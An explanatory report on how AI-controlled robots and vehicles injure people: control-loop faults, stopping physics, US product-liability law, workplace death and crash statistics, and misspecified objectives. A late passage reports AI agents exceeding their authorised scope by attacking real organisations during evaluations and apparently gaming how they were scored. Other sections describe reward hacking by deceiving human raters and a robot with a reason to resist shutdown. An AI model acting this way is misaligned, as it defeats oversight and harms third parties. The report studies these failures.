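# Physical harm from AI-controlled machines and who is responsible for it

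## How computer-controlled machines injure people and who can be held responsible

Software controls how self-driving cars, factory arms, delivery robots and humanoid robots move. American car factories began using industrial robots in the second half of the twentieth century, and for decades most of these robots repeated a programmed path behind a fence. Many newer machines use artificial intelligence (AI), software trained on large numbers of examples, to work out from camera and sensor readings what is around them and how to move next. Engineers call this field physical AI or embodied AI. These machines share streets, shops and warehouses with people who have no training in robotics, and a software error can break a bone or kill someone.

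After an injury, investigators and courts want to know how it happened and who is responsible. Responsibility depends heavily on the cause. The same leg injury could be the responsibility of a warehouse company that ran a sound robot too fast or of a manufacturer whose robot could not detect a leg.

### From sensor to contact

*Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes robot control as a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Software uses the measurements to estimate where things are and how they are moving, and a planner or trained model selects an action. A controller converts that action into commands for the motors, which move the body. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

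Faults can enter at every step. A monograph also called *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a mobile robot that drives from a dim room into bright light. The camera image is almost pure white for a few frames while the exposure adjusts. If the software treats those frames as reliable, it may fail to detect a person ahead, and the planner will then produce a route that looks sensible but runs into them.

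An accurate estimate can also be out of date by the time the machine acts on it because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the world keeps moving while the computer works. A controller that normally updates every 10 milliseconds might stall for 100 because another process blocks it, and a machine travelling at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in that time. Even a model that computes an answer in 5 milliseconds is of little use if its input has waited 100 milliseconds in a queue.

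Planning can go wrong even when the machine's estimate of its surroundings is correct and current, for instance when the planner assumes that a pedestrian will keep walking and she stops. If something blocks a robot's joint, the controller may keep driving the motor because the joint has not reached its target, and the obstruction may be a person's arm. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, because a balancing humanoid falls over without it and a robot arm holding a heavy part may drop it.

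An independent safeguard, such as a force limit or a separate scanner wired to the brakes, can keep a wrong output at one step from hurting anyone. It has to be independent because a route planned from a faulty estimate will usually pass the planner's own check against that same estimate.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes how the international machinery standard ISO 12100 distinguishes between a hazard (a potential source of harm), a hazardous situation (a person exposed to a hazard), and the harm itself. A fence removes the exposure without improving the robot's software. Old factory robots could be crude because fences kept people away from them, whereas a robot without a fence depends much more on its sensors.

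### Speed, energy and stopping distance

Two formulas from school physics govern how bad a collision can be and whether the machine can avoid it. The kinetic energy of a moving machine is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here t is the reaction time, from when a person enters the sensors' view until the brakes act, and a is the deceleration.

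A warehouse robot that weighs 300 kilograms with its load and travels at 2 metres per second, a slow jog, has 600 joules of kinetic energy. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.6 metres before braking and 1.0 metre while braking, so it needs 1.6 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second, it has 150 joules and stops in 0.55 metres. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter and the stopping distance to about a third.

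The risk of injury is not proportional to a machine's kinetic energy. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a 133-kilogram mobility device into the lower leg of an adult crash-test dummy. They estimated the probability of a broken shinbone at 7.7% at 1.0 metre per second, 14.9% at 1.5 and 33.2% at 3.1. From the slowest test to the fastest, the energy rose almost tenfold and the probability a little over fourfold. In their simulations of blows to the head, extra mass above 20 kilograms made little difference, because a heavy machine barely slows when it hits something as light as a head. A soft rubber surface reduced the peak acceleration by up to 82%.

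The study's abstract gives risks below 5% at speeds under 1.5 metres per second, but the shinbone figures are higher than that even at walking pace. The 5% figure may cover only serious injuries, and the study rates the leg injuries as moderate. The leg figures still matter when setting a speed limit for a robot near elderly people, because the study puts the fracture risk at 1.68 times the baseline for men over 70 and 1.89 times for women over 70.

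### Six sources of injury

The loop shows where a fault enters but not why nobody prevented it, which is usually what a court wants to know. Injuries from these machines have six main sources, and one accident often has several.

Failures of sensing or estimation can make a machine miss or misread a hazard, for example by not detecting a person in front of it or by classifying a leg as a shadow. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined reports of severe injuries to American workers between 2015 and 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. It concluded that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual arms and legs.

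An objective is misspecified when designers give a system a goal, or a quantity to minimise, that leaves out something they care about. Every component may still work as designed. For example, if a route planner's score (its reward function, in systems that learn by trial and error) counts travel time and battery charge but not distance from people, the planner will favour a quick route that passes close to them.

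Machines also injure people when used outside their operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions they are meant to work in. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI-controlled machines, describes considerable potential for accidents where the world does not closely match the developers' training data. Conventional robots have a milder form of this problem. OSHA, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, notes in its technical manual that a change to the workpiece or the surroundings can change a robot's movements.

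Weak supervision means that a human was supposed to catch the failure and did not. The person may have been looking at a phone or watching too many machines, or the warning may have come only a second before they had to act. It is a little unfair to call all of these human error, since whoever designed the job decided how many machines one person would watch and how much warning they would get.

Missing physical safeguards are the most ordinary source of injury. In one of OSHA's examples, a worker walked into a robot's area during automatic operation and nothing stopped the machine. The back of the robot pinned the worker against a post.

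Faulty maintenance or updates can also cause injuries. OSHA describes a service worker who wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include an employee who broke a leg in August 2020 while adjusting a sensor. Software changes are a less visible risk, because a new version may behave differently from the one that engineers tested. OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to check whether anyone has altered the settings since the last inspection.

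The reflector accident could also be classified as a case of missing safeguards, since better safeguarding would have prevented the restart. The classification can affect who pays damages, so each defendant in a lawsuit will prefer the one that makes someone else responsible.

### The possible defendants

The developer designs or trains the system that controls the machine. A component supplier sells parts for the machine, such as a laser scanner or a motor. An integrator combines robots, sensors and software from several suppliers into a working installation. The deployer puts the machine to use and decides where it runs, for what purpose and under what supervision. A supervisor or user watches or operates the machine. This person may be a remote operator, a shift supervisor, or the safety driver who sits in a test car to take over when the system fails. If the injured person was at work,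 there is also an employer, who is often the deployer.

One company can hold several of these roles. A robotaxi firm that writes its own software and runs its own cars is both developer and deployer, and OSHA treats a factory that assembles its own robot line as an integrator.

Under the standards OSHA cites, the manufacturer and the integrator are responsible for safeguarding first, and then the employer. The manufacturer must supply information on safe operation and maintenance. The integrator must analyse the hazards of each installation, ideally with the workers who will use it. The employer should verify the safeguards before the first start and keep checking them afterwards, including whether the robot still stops within its safety distance. Worn brakes reduce the robot's deceleration (a in the stopping formula) and so lengthen its stopping distance, which means a fence or scanner zone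 that was far enough away last year may now be too close.

### What an injured person has to prove

The rules here are American and vary by state. A negligence claim alleges carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was damage. This is the usual claim against a careless driver, and it also fits a deployer who skipped an inspection.

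Strict product liability removes the need to prove that a manufacturer was careless, but the product must still have been defective. Open Casebook, a law textbook, gives the example of a driver who ploughed into a bicycle shop in a car that had nothing wrong with it, which leaves no basis for a product claim. Model instructions for Californian juries, such as the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2017), recognise three kinds of defect, and bystanders can claim as well as buyers.

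A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a miswired sensor, while a design defect is a flaw in every unit. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, including when it was misused in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. The other common test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, taking into account any safer design that was feasible.

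Legal 500's *Products Liability in Robotics* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley Hoag, argues that neither the consumer test nor the risk test fits autonomous machines well. That seems right, at least for the consumer test, because few people have a settled expectation of how a humanoid robot should behave on a wet floor. Under the risk test, engineers can at least debate specific design changes, such as a different sensor or a lower speed limit.

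Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a danger or limit of the product. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) restricts this to risks that the maker knew about, or could have known about from accepted science, at the time of sale. The hard part of warning about an AI system is explaining its operating domain (the conditions it is designed to work in) in plain words, and getting that warning to supervisors and bystanders as well as the purchasing department.

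All these claims require proof of causation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) requires the defect to be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, so a claimant cannot recover for a defect that made no difference. Comparative fault then reduces the award by the claimant's own share of the blame. For example, a claimant who has $200,000 in damages and is 30% at fault receives $140,000. Justia's *Series 1200*, a list of the California jury instructions, includes a separate instruction on the fault of third persons. States differ on whether the victim can collect the whole sum from one defendant.

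Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to products and negligence to services. Legal 500 reports that courts increasingly apply product liability rules to software and AI systems, including robots that a company installs at a customer's site and then monitors and updates remotely. Foley Hoag, the law firm giving this warning, sells advice to robot makers on the risk, so it has a financial interest in raising it.

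Component suppliers have some protection from liability. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, put the usual rule in section 5 of its Third Restatement on product liability, which The Florida Bar reprints. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building a sound component into a product and thereby helped make that product defective. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the section in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

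Alcoa, an aluminium company, built a Toshiba motor controller into a larger system that injured a worker, and a jury awarded him and his wife $430,610 against Toshiba. Because the controller worked as designed, the Texas appeal depended, according to Justice Carter in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, on whether Toshiba had substantially participated in the integration. A firm that supplies a trained model and then spends months tuning it on the customer's robot would have a harder time denying substantial participation than one that only ships the product.

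In most American states, injured workers generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. In exchange, they receive workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays for medical care and part of their lost wages without proof of fault. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, counted 1,076 claims that cost $8.3 million in total, or about $7,700 each. These payments do not cover pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker has good reason to look for a manufacturer to sue.

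California makes an exception for employers who manufacture the defective product themselves, but under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2803. Employer's Defective Product* (2023), it applies only if the employer sold, leased or otherwise transferred the product to an independent third party who then provided it for the worker's use. A company that builds robots only for its own warehouses would not meet that condition.

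### Civil, criminal and regulatory responsibility

The claims described so far are civil. The injured person sues for money and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes a person or company and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. Ordinary carelessness is often not enough for a conviction. A manager who switched off a scanner after two earlier injuries would be more likely to be convicted than one who misread a manual.

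Regulators can act without waiting for either kind of case. They can investigate, order repairs or recalls, impose fines and withdraw permits, but these measures usually don't compensate the victim. The National Law Review notes that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires crash reports and investigates self-driving cars but leaves courts and states to decide who is at fault. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer or operator when a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving system (the hardware and software that do the whole task of driving) is engaged. The state's motor vehicle department considers these notices when deciding on permits.

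### A broken leg in a warehouse

The 300-kilogram robot described earlier is travelling at 2 metres per second when a worker steps out from between two racks 1.2 metres ahead of it. The robot hits her and breaks her shinbone. This example is invented but typical of real accidents. Of the 77 accidents in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, mobile robots caused 23, and the typical injury was a fractured leg or foot. The warehouse company that employs the worker bought the robot from a developer and had an integrator install it.

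Suppose first that the scanner detected her leg but the developer's software discarded the reading, because a filter removes narrow objects near the floor as noise. Every unit has the filter, so her claim is for a design defect and the developer is the likely defendant. Its lawyers will use the stopping formula to argue that the robot needed 1.6 metres to stop, so even with perfect detection it would have hit her at about 1.3 metres per second. She can reply that the impact would then have carried 240 joules instead of 600 and might not have broken the bone. She can also argue that a robot unable to stop in the aisles it was sold for has a second design defect.

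If the filter is fine but this one scanner instead left its factory with a loose connection and stopped sensing its surroundings, the supplier is liable because the part itself was defective. The developer is probably liable too, because it sold a robot containing a manufacturing defect, and it may seek repayment from the supplier.

The robot may instead have worked correctly, but the integrator laid out the site so that workers step from the racks straight into the robot lane, with no barrier and no speed reduction. In that case responsibility shifts to the integrator, whose hazard analysis should have caught the danger. The warehouse company approved the layout, but workers' compensation shields it from the injured worker's lawsuit.

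In another version, the manual limits the robot to 1.5 metres per second wherever people walk, but the warehouse manager raised the limit to clear a backlog. At the original limit, the robot would have stopped in about 1.0 metre, roughly 20 centimetres short of her. The deployer is clearly at fault, and OSHA might fine it. She still cannot sue the deployer for negligence, although a visiting lorry driver with the same fracture could. Her lawyer will therefore ask why the software allowed the change and whether the developer should have foreseen that a manager under time pressure would make it.

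Finally, suppose that the robot had already stopped for an obstacle, and a remote supervisor in charge of thirty machines cleared the alarm without looking at the camera. The supervisor was negligent, and an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence on the job. If the warehouse company employs the supervisor, the injured worker must again rely on workers' compensation. If the supervisor works for the developer, which sells monitoring as part of the package, the worker can sue the developer.

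## Killer robots in fiction and injuries on record

In every version of the warehouse accident, a person designed, installed, changed or overlooked something, and the robot hit the worker without intending to. In some of the most famous robot stories, by contrast, the machine means to kill.

### What causes the harm in four well-known stories

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In it, a company mass-produces artificial workers, who rebel and kill nearly everyone. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity. It then sends a killing machine in human form back in time to murder the future mother of the man who leads the survivors.

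Isaac Asimov disliked this plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". The robots in his stories obey three built-in laws. They may not harm a human or allow harm through inaction, they must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium they need to survive. Its makers have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive, and approaching the selenium pool would endanger it. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the weak order and the strong self-protection balance, while the men run out of time. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated researcher tells a robot to get lost, so it hides among dozens of identical machines.

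HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on board. The film leaves the reason partly open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year attributes the killings to a conflict between HAL's design and its orders. HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, and the mission's planners then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. The astronauts' families would have a decent negligence claim against the planners, who are the deployer in this report's terms.

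### Research on the stories and on public fears

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) summarises discussions from four workshops with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars and journalists. It is not a systematic review. The participants concluded that English-language stories favour humanlike machines and extreme outcomes. They said that film needs bodies and actors, and that a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull. One analysis presented at the workshops used a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

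The report warns that false fears can distract the public and lead to bad regulation, and it notes that many British news outlets illustrate articles on AI safety with the Terminator. But it also notes that some participants thought public fear of nuclear power had helped make its developers pay attention to safety.

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the British population. They asked about eight ideas about AI, four hopes and four fears, that Cave and Dihal had drawn from earlier work on fiction and other writing. The fear they called "Uprising" was familiar to 44% of respondents. It worried 45% and excited 7%, and 30% thought it likely to come true. Losing jobs and relationships to machines worried 51%.

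These figures are weaker evidence of a fear of killer robots than the label suggests. Respondents read that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions neither revolt nor violence. The survey also can't show that films caused the worry. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction of any kind and two named *The Terminator*.

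In a March 2026 survey of 2,023 American adults, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would ease their concerns, according to Yanni India News' *Ford BlueCruise Linked To 3 Deaths* (2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for such requirements, commissioned the survey.

### Robot deaths in American workplaces

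*OUTPUT*, an article on robots in the arts, describes George Devol and Joseph Engelberger as deeply fascinated by the robots in Asimov's stories. In 1959 the two men devised the Unimate, often considered the first industrial robot arm, which was first used successfully at a General Motors die-casting plant. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. Robots that serve die-casting and moulding machines were the most common type involved, accounting for six of them.

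Layne searched a federal census of deaths at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the descriptions to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. When the description gave the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

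Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each five- or six-year period. Over roughly the same time, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, although worldwide installations are a poor measure of the number of robots in American factories.

The true death toll is probably higher than 41. Layne suspects an undercount because his search relied on a short list of words and some descriptions had little detail. EHS Today reported that his institute, NIOSH, the federal body for research on workplace safety, had earlier found at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more in a shorter period. A looser definition of "robot" might explain the gap, and the CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says that injury records lack standard codes for robots. Official accounts also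 differ on the first death. *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a federal report on a worker whom a robot trapped against a pole, calls the death the first documented case in the country, but Layne dates the first to 1979.

Nonfatal injuries are much harder to count than deaths, and Layne's census leaves them out. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* lists 369 robot accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

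### Crash reports from automated cars

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Companies must report crashes involving these systems only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

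*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. In 97% of 446 rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one. A car that stops in a bad place may still have contributed to the crash, but the number of crashes doesn't show how many people automated cars have run over.

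Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, show how much raw counts of crash reports can mislead. They found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 reports up to December 2024, because companies file updates and several firms may report the same crash. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that 22% of these were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. None of the reports described a death. The researchers' judgement of seriousness was subjective, although at least two of the three had to agree on each case or settle it by discussion.

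The figures for driver assistance are larger and less reliable. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* attributes 3,763 incidents to Tesla up to May 2026, or 85% of all reports on such systems. In April, the Dawn Project (2026), which campaigns against Tesla's software, gave totals of 3,069 crashes and 59 deaths. The two totals differ by 694, and even three months at the record rate of 207 would add only 621 crashes, so the sources probably also count differently. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

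The reports show only that companies reported a system in use shortly before the crash, not that the software caused any of these deaths. According to Artvoice, Tesla has withheld the written description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, so outsiders usually cannot tell what happened.

Comparing manufacturers is also hard because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that waits for owners to complain. Tesla's 85% may partly reflect this difference. For scale, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) gives NHTSA's estimate of 16,750 deaths from all causes on American roads in the first half of 2026.

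### Intent, machines, warnings and human decisions

Skynet and Čapek's robots set out to kill. Layne's summary of the workplace deaths does not suggest that any robot had a goal of hurting anyone. Most of the machines were traditional industrial robots, which probably had no representation of a person. A robot arm that repeats a programmed path will follow it even if someone is in the way.

Robots that have killed people at work also look different from those in films. They are typically bolted to the floor and lack the faces that film killers usually have. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in July 2026, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of their machines. This is weak reassurance because the makers have an interest in the answer, humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces, and at least one company's robots work inside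 a plexiglass cage. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and engineers in the industry worry about one losing power and falling on someone.

Films usually give the audience a warning. The astronauts begin to distrust HAL after it reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound. Before a real accident, the machine may appear to be working perfectly. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who, in 2018, adjusted a sensor, watched the robots complete two normal cycles, and was killed after entering the area during the third. Layne recommends shutting the machine down completely and locking the power off so that no one can restart it during the work. That would have helped here, while more caution about strange behaviour would not have.

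Human decisions also contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024, in which Ford SUVs using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that both drivers had relied too heavily on the system (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). One was probably distracted by a navigation screen, and the other was drunk, speeding and using a phone. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The board also criticised the federal rules and Ford's implementation of BlueCruise, and found that the system for detecting distracted drivers had missed glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. That is consistent with the board's criticism, because a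 monitoring system may work as designed and still let a driver look away for too long.

### Whether fiction misleads

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument against focusing on hostile robots. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the danger lies in a machine that competently pursues an objective its designers got wrong, even without malice. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If Russell is right, people who watch for hostility in machines will miss badly written objectives.

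Russell's own examples weaken the charge against fiction as a whole. He likes the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Asimov's robot circles the selenium pool because two of its goals are badly weighted, which is almost what engineers now call a specification failure. HAL's orders contradict each other. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", which the Royal Society also discusses, humanity depends on a single vast system that breaks down. Even Skynet, according to the 1991 sequel, attacks only after its operators try to switch it off. The criticism applies more to the pictures of metal skulls used to illustrate news articles than to many of the stories.

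It is also too early to replace the killer robot with Russell's competent one when describing how machines hurt people. Most of the robots in Layne's study were probably neither hostile nor clever, and the usual remedy was a lock on the power supply. Russell's argument matters more for machines that choose their own actions, which were rare in factories before 2017.

Some AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, went beyond their authorised scope in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during similar tests. The reported targets were computer systems, not robots or vehicles, so any bodily injury would have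 been indirect, for instance through a failure of hospital equipment. These incidents make stories about disobedient machines harder to dismiss as pure invention, but they are poor evidence of hostility, since METR judged that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. They also reveal little about how robots and cars injure people today. If similar software controlled a forklift, however, exceeding its authorised scope might mean driving into an aisle full of people.

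## Objectives that leave out a danger: experiments with robots

Engineers usually write a robot's objective as a reward function, which gives better results a higher score, or as a cost function, which gives them a lower one. The route planner described earlier had a misspecified objective because its score left out the distance from people.

Some robots compute the score each time they choose a path. Others are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries many actions and the score determines which ones it learns to repeat. If the score leaves out a danger, engineers can fix the first kind of robot by editing the formula, but they have to retrain the second kind.

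### A person in the path of a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm moves parts from a tray to a conveyor. Its cost function adds the time in seconds (T) to a hundredth of the energy in joules (E):

C = T + 0.01E

The direct path takes 2 seconds and uses 100 joules, for a penalty of 3.0 points, but it crosses the space where a worker leans in to clear away scraps. A path around that space takes 3 seconds and uses 140 joules, for a penalty of 4.4 points. The planner picks the direct path whether or not the worker is there, because her position doesn't affect either penalty.

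The obvious fix is to add a penalty for entering the worker's space. A penalty of 1 point raises the direct path's total to 4.0, which is still lower than the detour's. A penalty of 2 raises it to 5.0, and the arm goes around her. But a penalty of 2 is enough only in this layout. If someone leaves a stack of crates by the conveyor and the detour now takes 5 seconds and 200 joules, the detour's total is 7.0 points and the arm goes back through the worker's space. With any fixed penalty, the planner will choose the direct path whenever the detour's total is higher.

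Uncertainty about whether she is there reduces the effect of the penalty further. If the software puts the probability at 10%, a planner that minimises the expected total of points counts only a tenth of the penalty. The direct path then totals 3.2 points, and even without the crates, the arm would go around only if the penalty exceeded 14 points.

Designers can replace the penalty with a hard constraint. The arm then rules out every path that comes within, say, half a metre of a person and takes the one with the fewest points from the rest, which here is the 7-point path around the crates. If the crates block that path too, the arm needs a fallback, such as waiting. The fallback can also leave out a danger. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi's fallback rule made it pull over with a pedestrian underneath it.

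If the cameras miss the worker, the robot can take a path straight through her and still comply with the distance rule. It can also pass her at full speed from 51 centimetres away, even if she is about to step forward. The rule doesn't cover a heavy part that flies out of the gripper, because the designers wrote it only for the arm. Limits on speed and contact force can reduce the injury when the distance rule fails.

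If the developer shipped the arm with a penalty of 1 point, an injured worker could argue that the design was defective and point to the constraint as a safer, feasible alternative. If the factory replaced the developer's constraint with a small penalty in order to speed up the line, the case would resemble that of the warehouse manager who raised the robot's speed limit.

### How sure a machine should be before it brakes

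A moving machine often has to decide whether to brake before it is certain that anything is there. Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a real hazard, F the cost of a false stop, and L the loss from a missed hazard. Braking costs F if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Braking is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides and dividing by F + L gives the threshold:

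p > F/(F + L)

This assumes that braking prevents the whole loss. If braking would only reduce the loss, L should be the part that braking prevents.

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the machine should brake when the probability of a collision reaches about 0.1%. If the designers set the penalty for hitting a person at only 10 times the penalty for a needless stop, it won't brake until the probability reaches 9.1%. The estimate usually rises as the machine gets closer and its sensors collect more readings, so a higher threshold usually means braking closer to the person.

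Take the 300-kilogram warehouse robot again, travelling at 2 metres per second and needing 1 metre to stop once its brakes act. Suppose the odds of a hazard, p/(1 − p), double every tenth of a second and reach 1 to 1,000 when the robot is 1.5 metres from a person. If the brakes act as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, the choice of L has these results:

| L as a multiple of F | Braking threshold | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
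|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.50 m | Stops 0.50 m short |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.84 m | Hits her at 0.8 m/s |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.17 m | Hits her at 1.8 m/s |

Each tenfold cut in L makes the robot brake a third of a second, or 66 centimetres, later. In the last row it hits her at nearly full speed, although its sensors work as well as in the first.

Designers have a reason not to set the threshold as low as possible. If a machine stops at an estimated probability of 0.1%, and the estimate is accurate, 999 of every 1,000 such stops are unnecessary. False stops can cause rear-end collisions on a road, and in a warehouse they can lead managers to switch the scanner off. Concern about false alarms led Uber's engineers to suppress some emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Better sensors reduce the conflict between preventing harm and avoiding false stops,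 because they distinguish people from shadows sooner.

Engineers may never write down a value for L, but any threshold implies one. A robot that brakes at 20% behaves as if hitting someone were only four times as bad as stopping for nothing. An expert witness could present that calculation in court, and it would reflect very badly on the developer. The developer might fairly reply that the formula treats each decision as the robot's last chance to brake. When a machine is still far away, waiting a tenth of a second for another reading adds little risk and can prevent a false stop.

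### The vase and the bucket

AI researchers often call the harm from this kind of omission a negative side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they would also need penalties for damaging walls, shorting sockets and causing any other damage they want to prevent.

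One way to discourage harm that a robot's objective leaves out is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot with a simple version of this penalty would also resist changes that people make. A better version compares the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box can cause harm.

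"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the job. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might disable its cameras. In 2017, OpenAI reported a case of reward hacking in a simulated robot it had trained to grasp an object. The training used the judgements of people who watched video clips, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

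*Parenting* (2019) sets up the same problem in a small grid world, a computer simulation made of coloured squares. A simulated gardener has to water dry plants, but stepping into a bucket makes the whole garden look watered, so a score that counts green squares rewards stepping into the bucket. The paper proposes training the gardener on the preferences of a human "parent", who would never prefer a clip of the gardener in the bucket. That works when the human can see what happened, but the camera angle fooled OpenAI's human evaluators.

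Much of the early research on side effects dealt with damage to objects, such as vases, more than injury to people. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey, found that existing methods generally targeted effects that were undesirable and significant but not critical to safety. Some of these methods let a robot give up a little performance to reduce its side effects, which is sensible when the harm is scratched furniture but poorly suited to deciding how often a robot arm may hit someone.

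### Penalties and limits in robot training

Researchers have since begun testing these ideas on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training such models in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one from another part of the home. The researchers measured how often it succeeded and added up the safety violations in each run, such as hitting furniture it had already seen, damaging fragile items, or touching a stove that was on.

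| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 82.2% success, 12.4 violations | 91.2% success, 7.1 violations | 60.5% success, 43.4 violations |
| Task reward minus a safety penalty | 75.0% success, 4.8 violations | 91.8% success, 7.5 violations | 45.0% success, 18.2 violations |
| Task reward with a limit on violations | 86.5% success, 1.9 violations | 92.8% success, 0.4 violations | 63.7% success, 8.1 violations |

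The penalty had the same weakness as the one in the robot-arm example. It cut violations by more than half in the fetching task but also lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points, and it did not help at all in the picking-up task. The limit did better on every measure. With the limit, the software adjusts the weight of the penalty throughout training to keep violations near the limit, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

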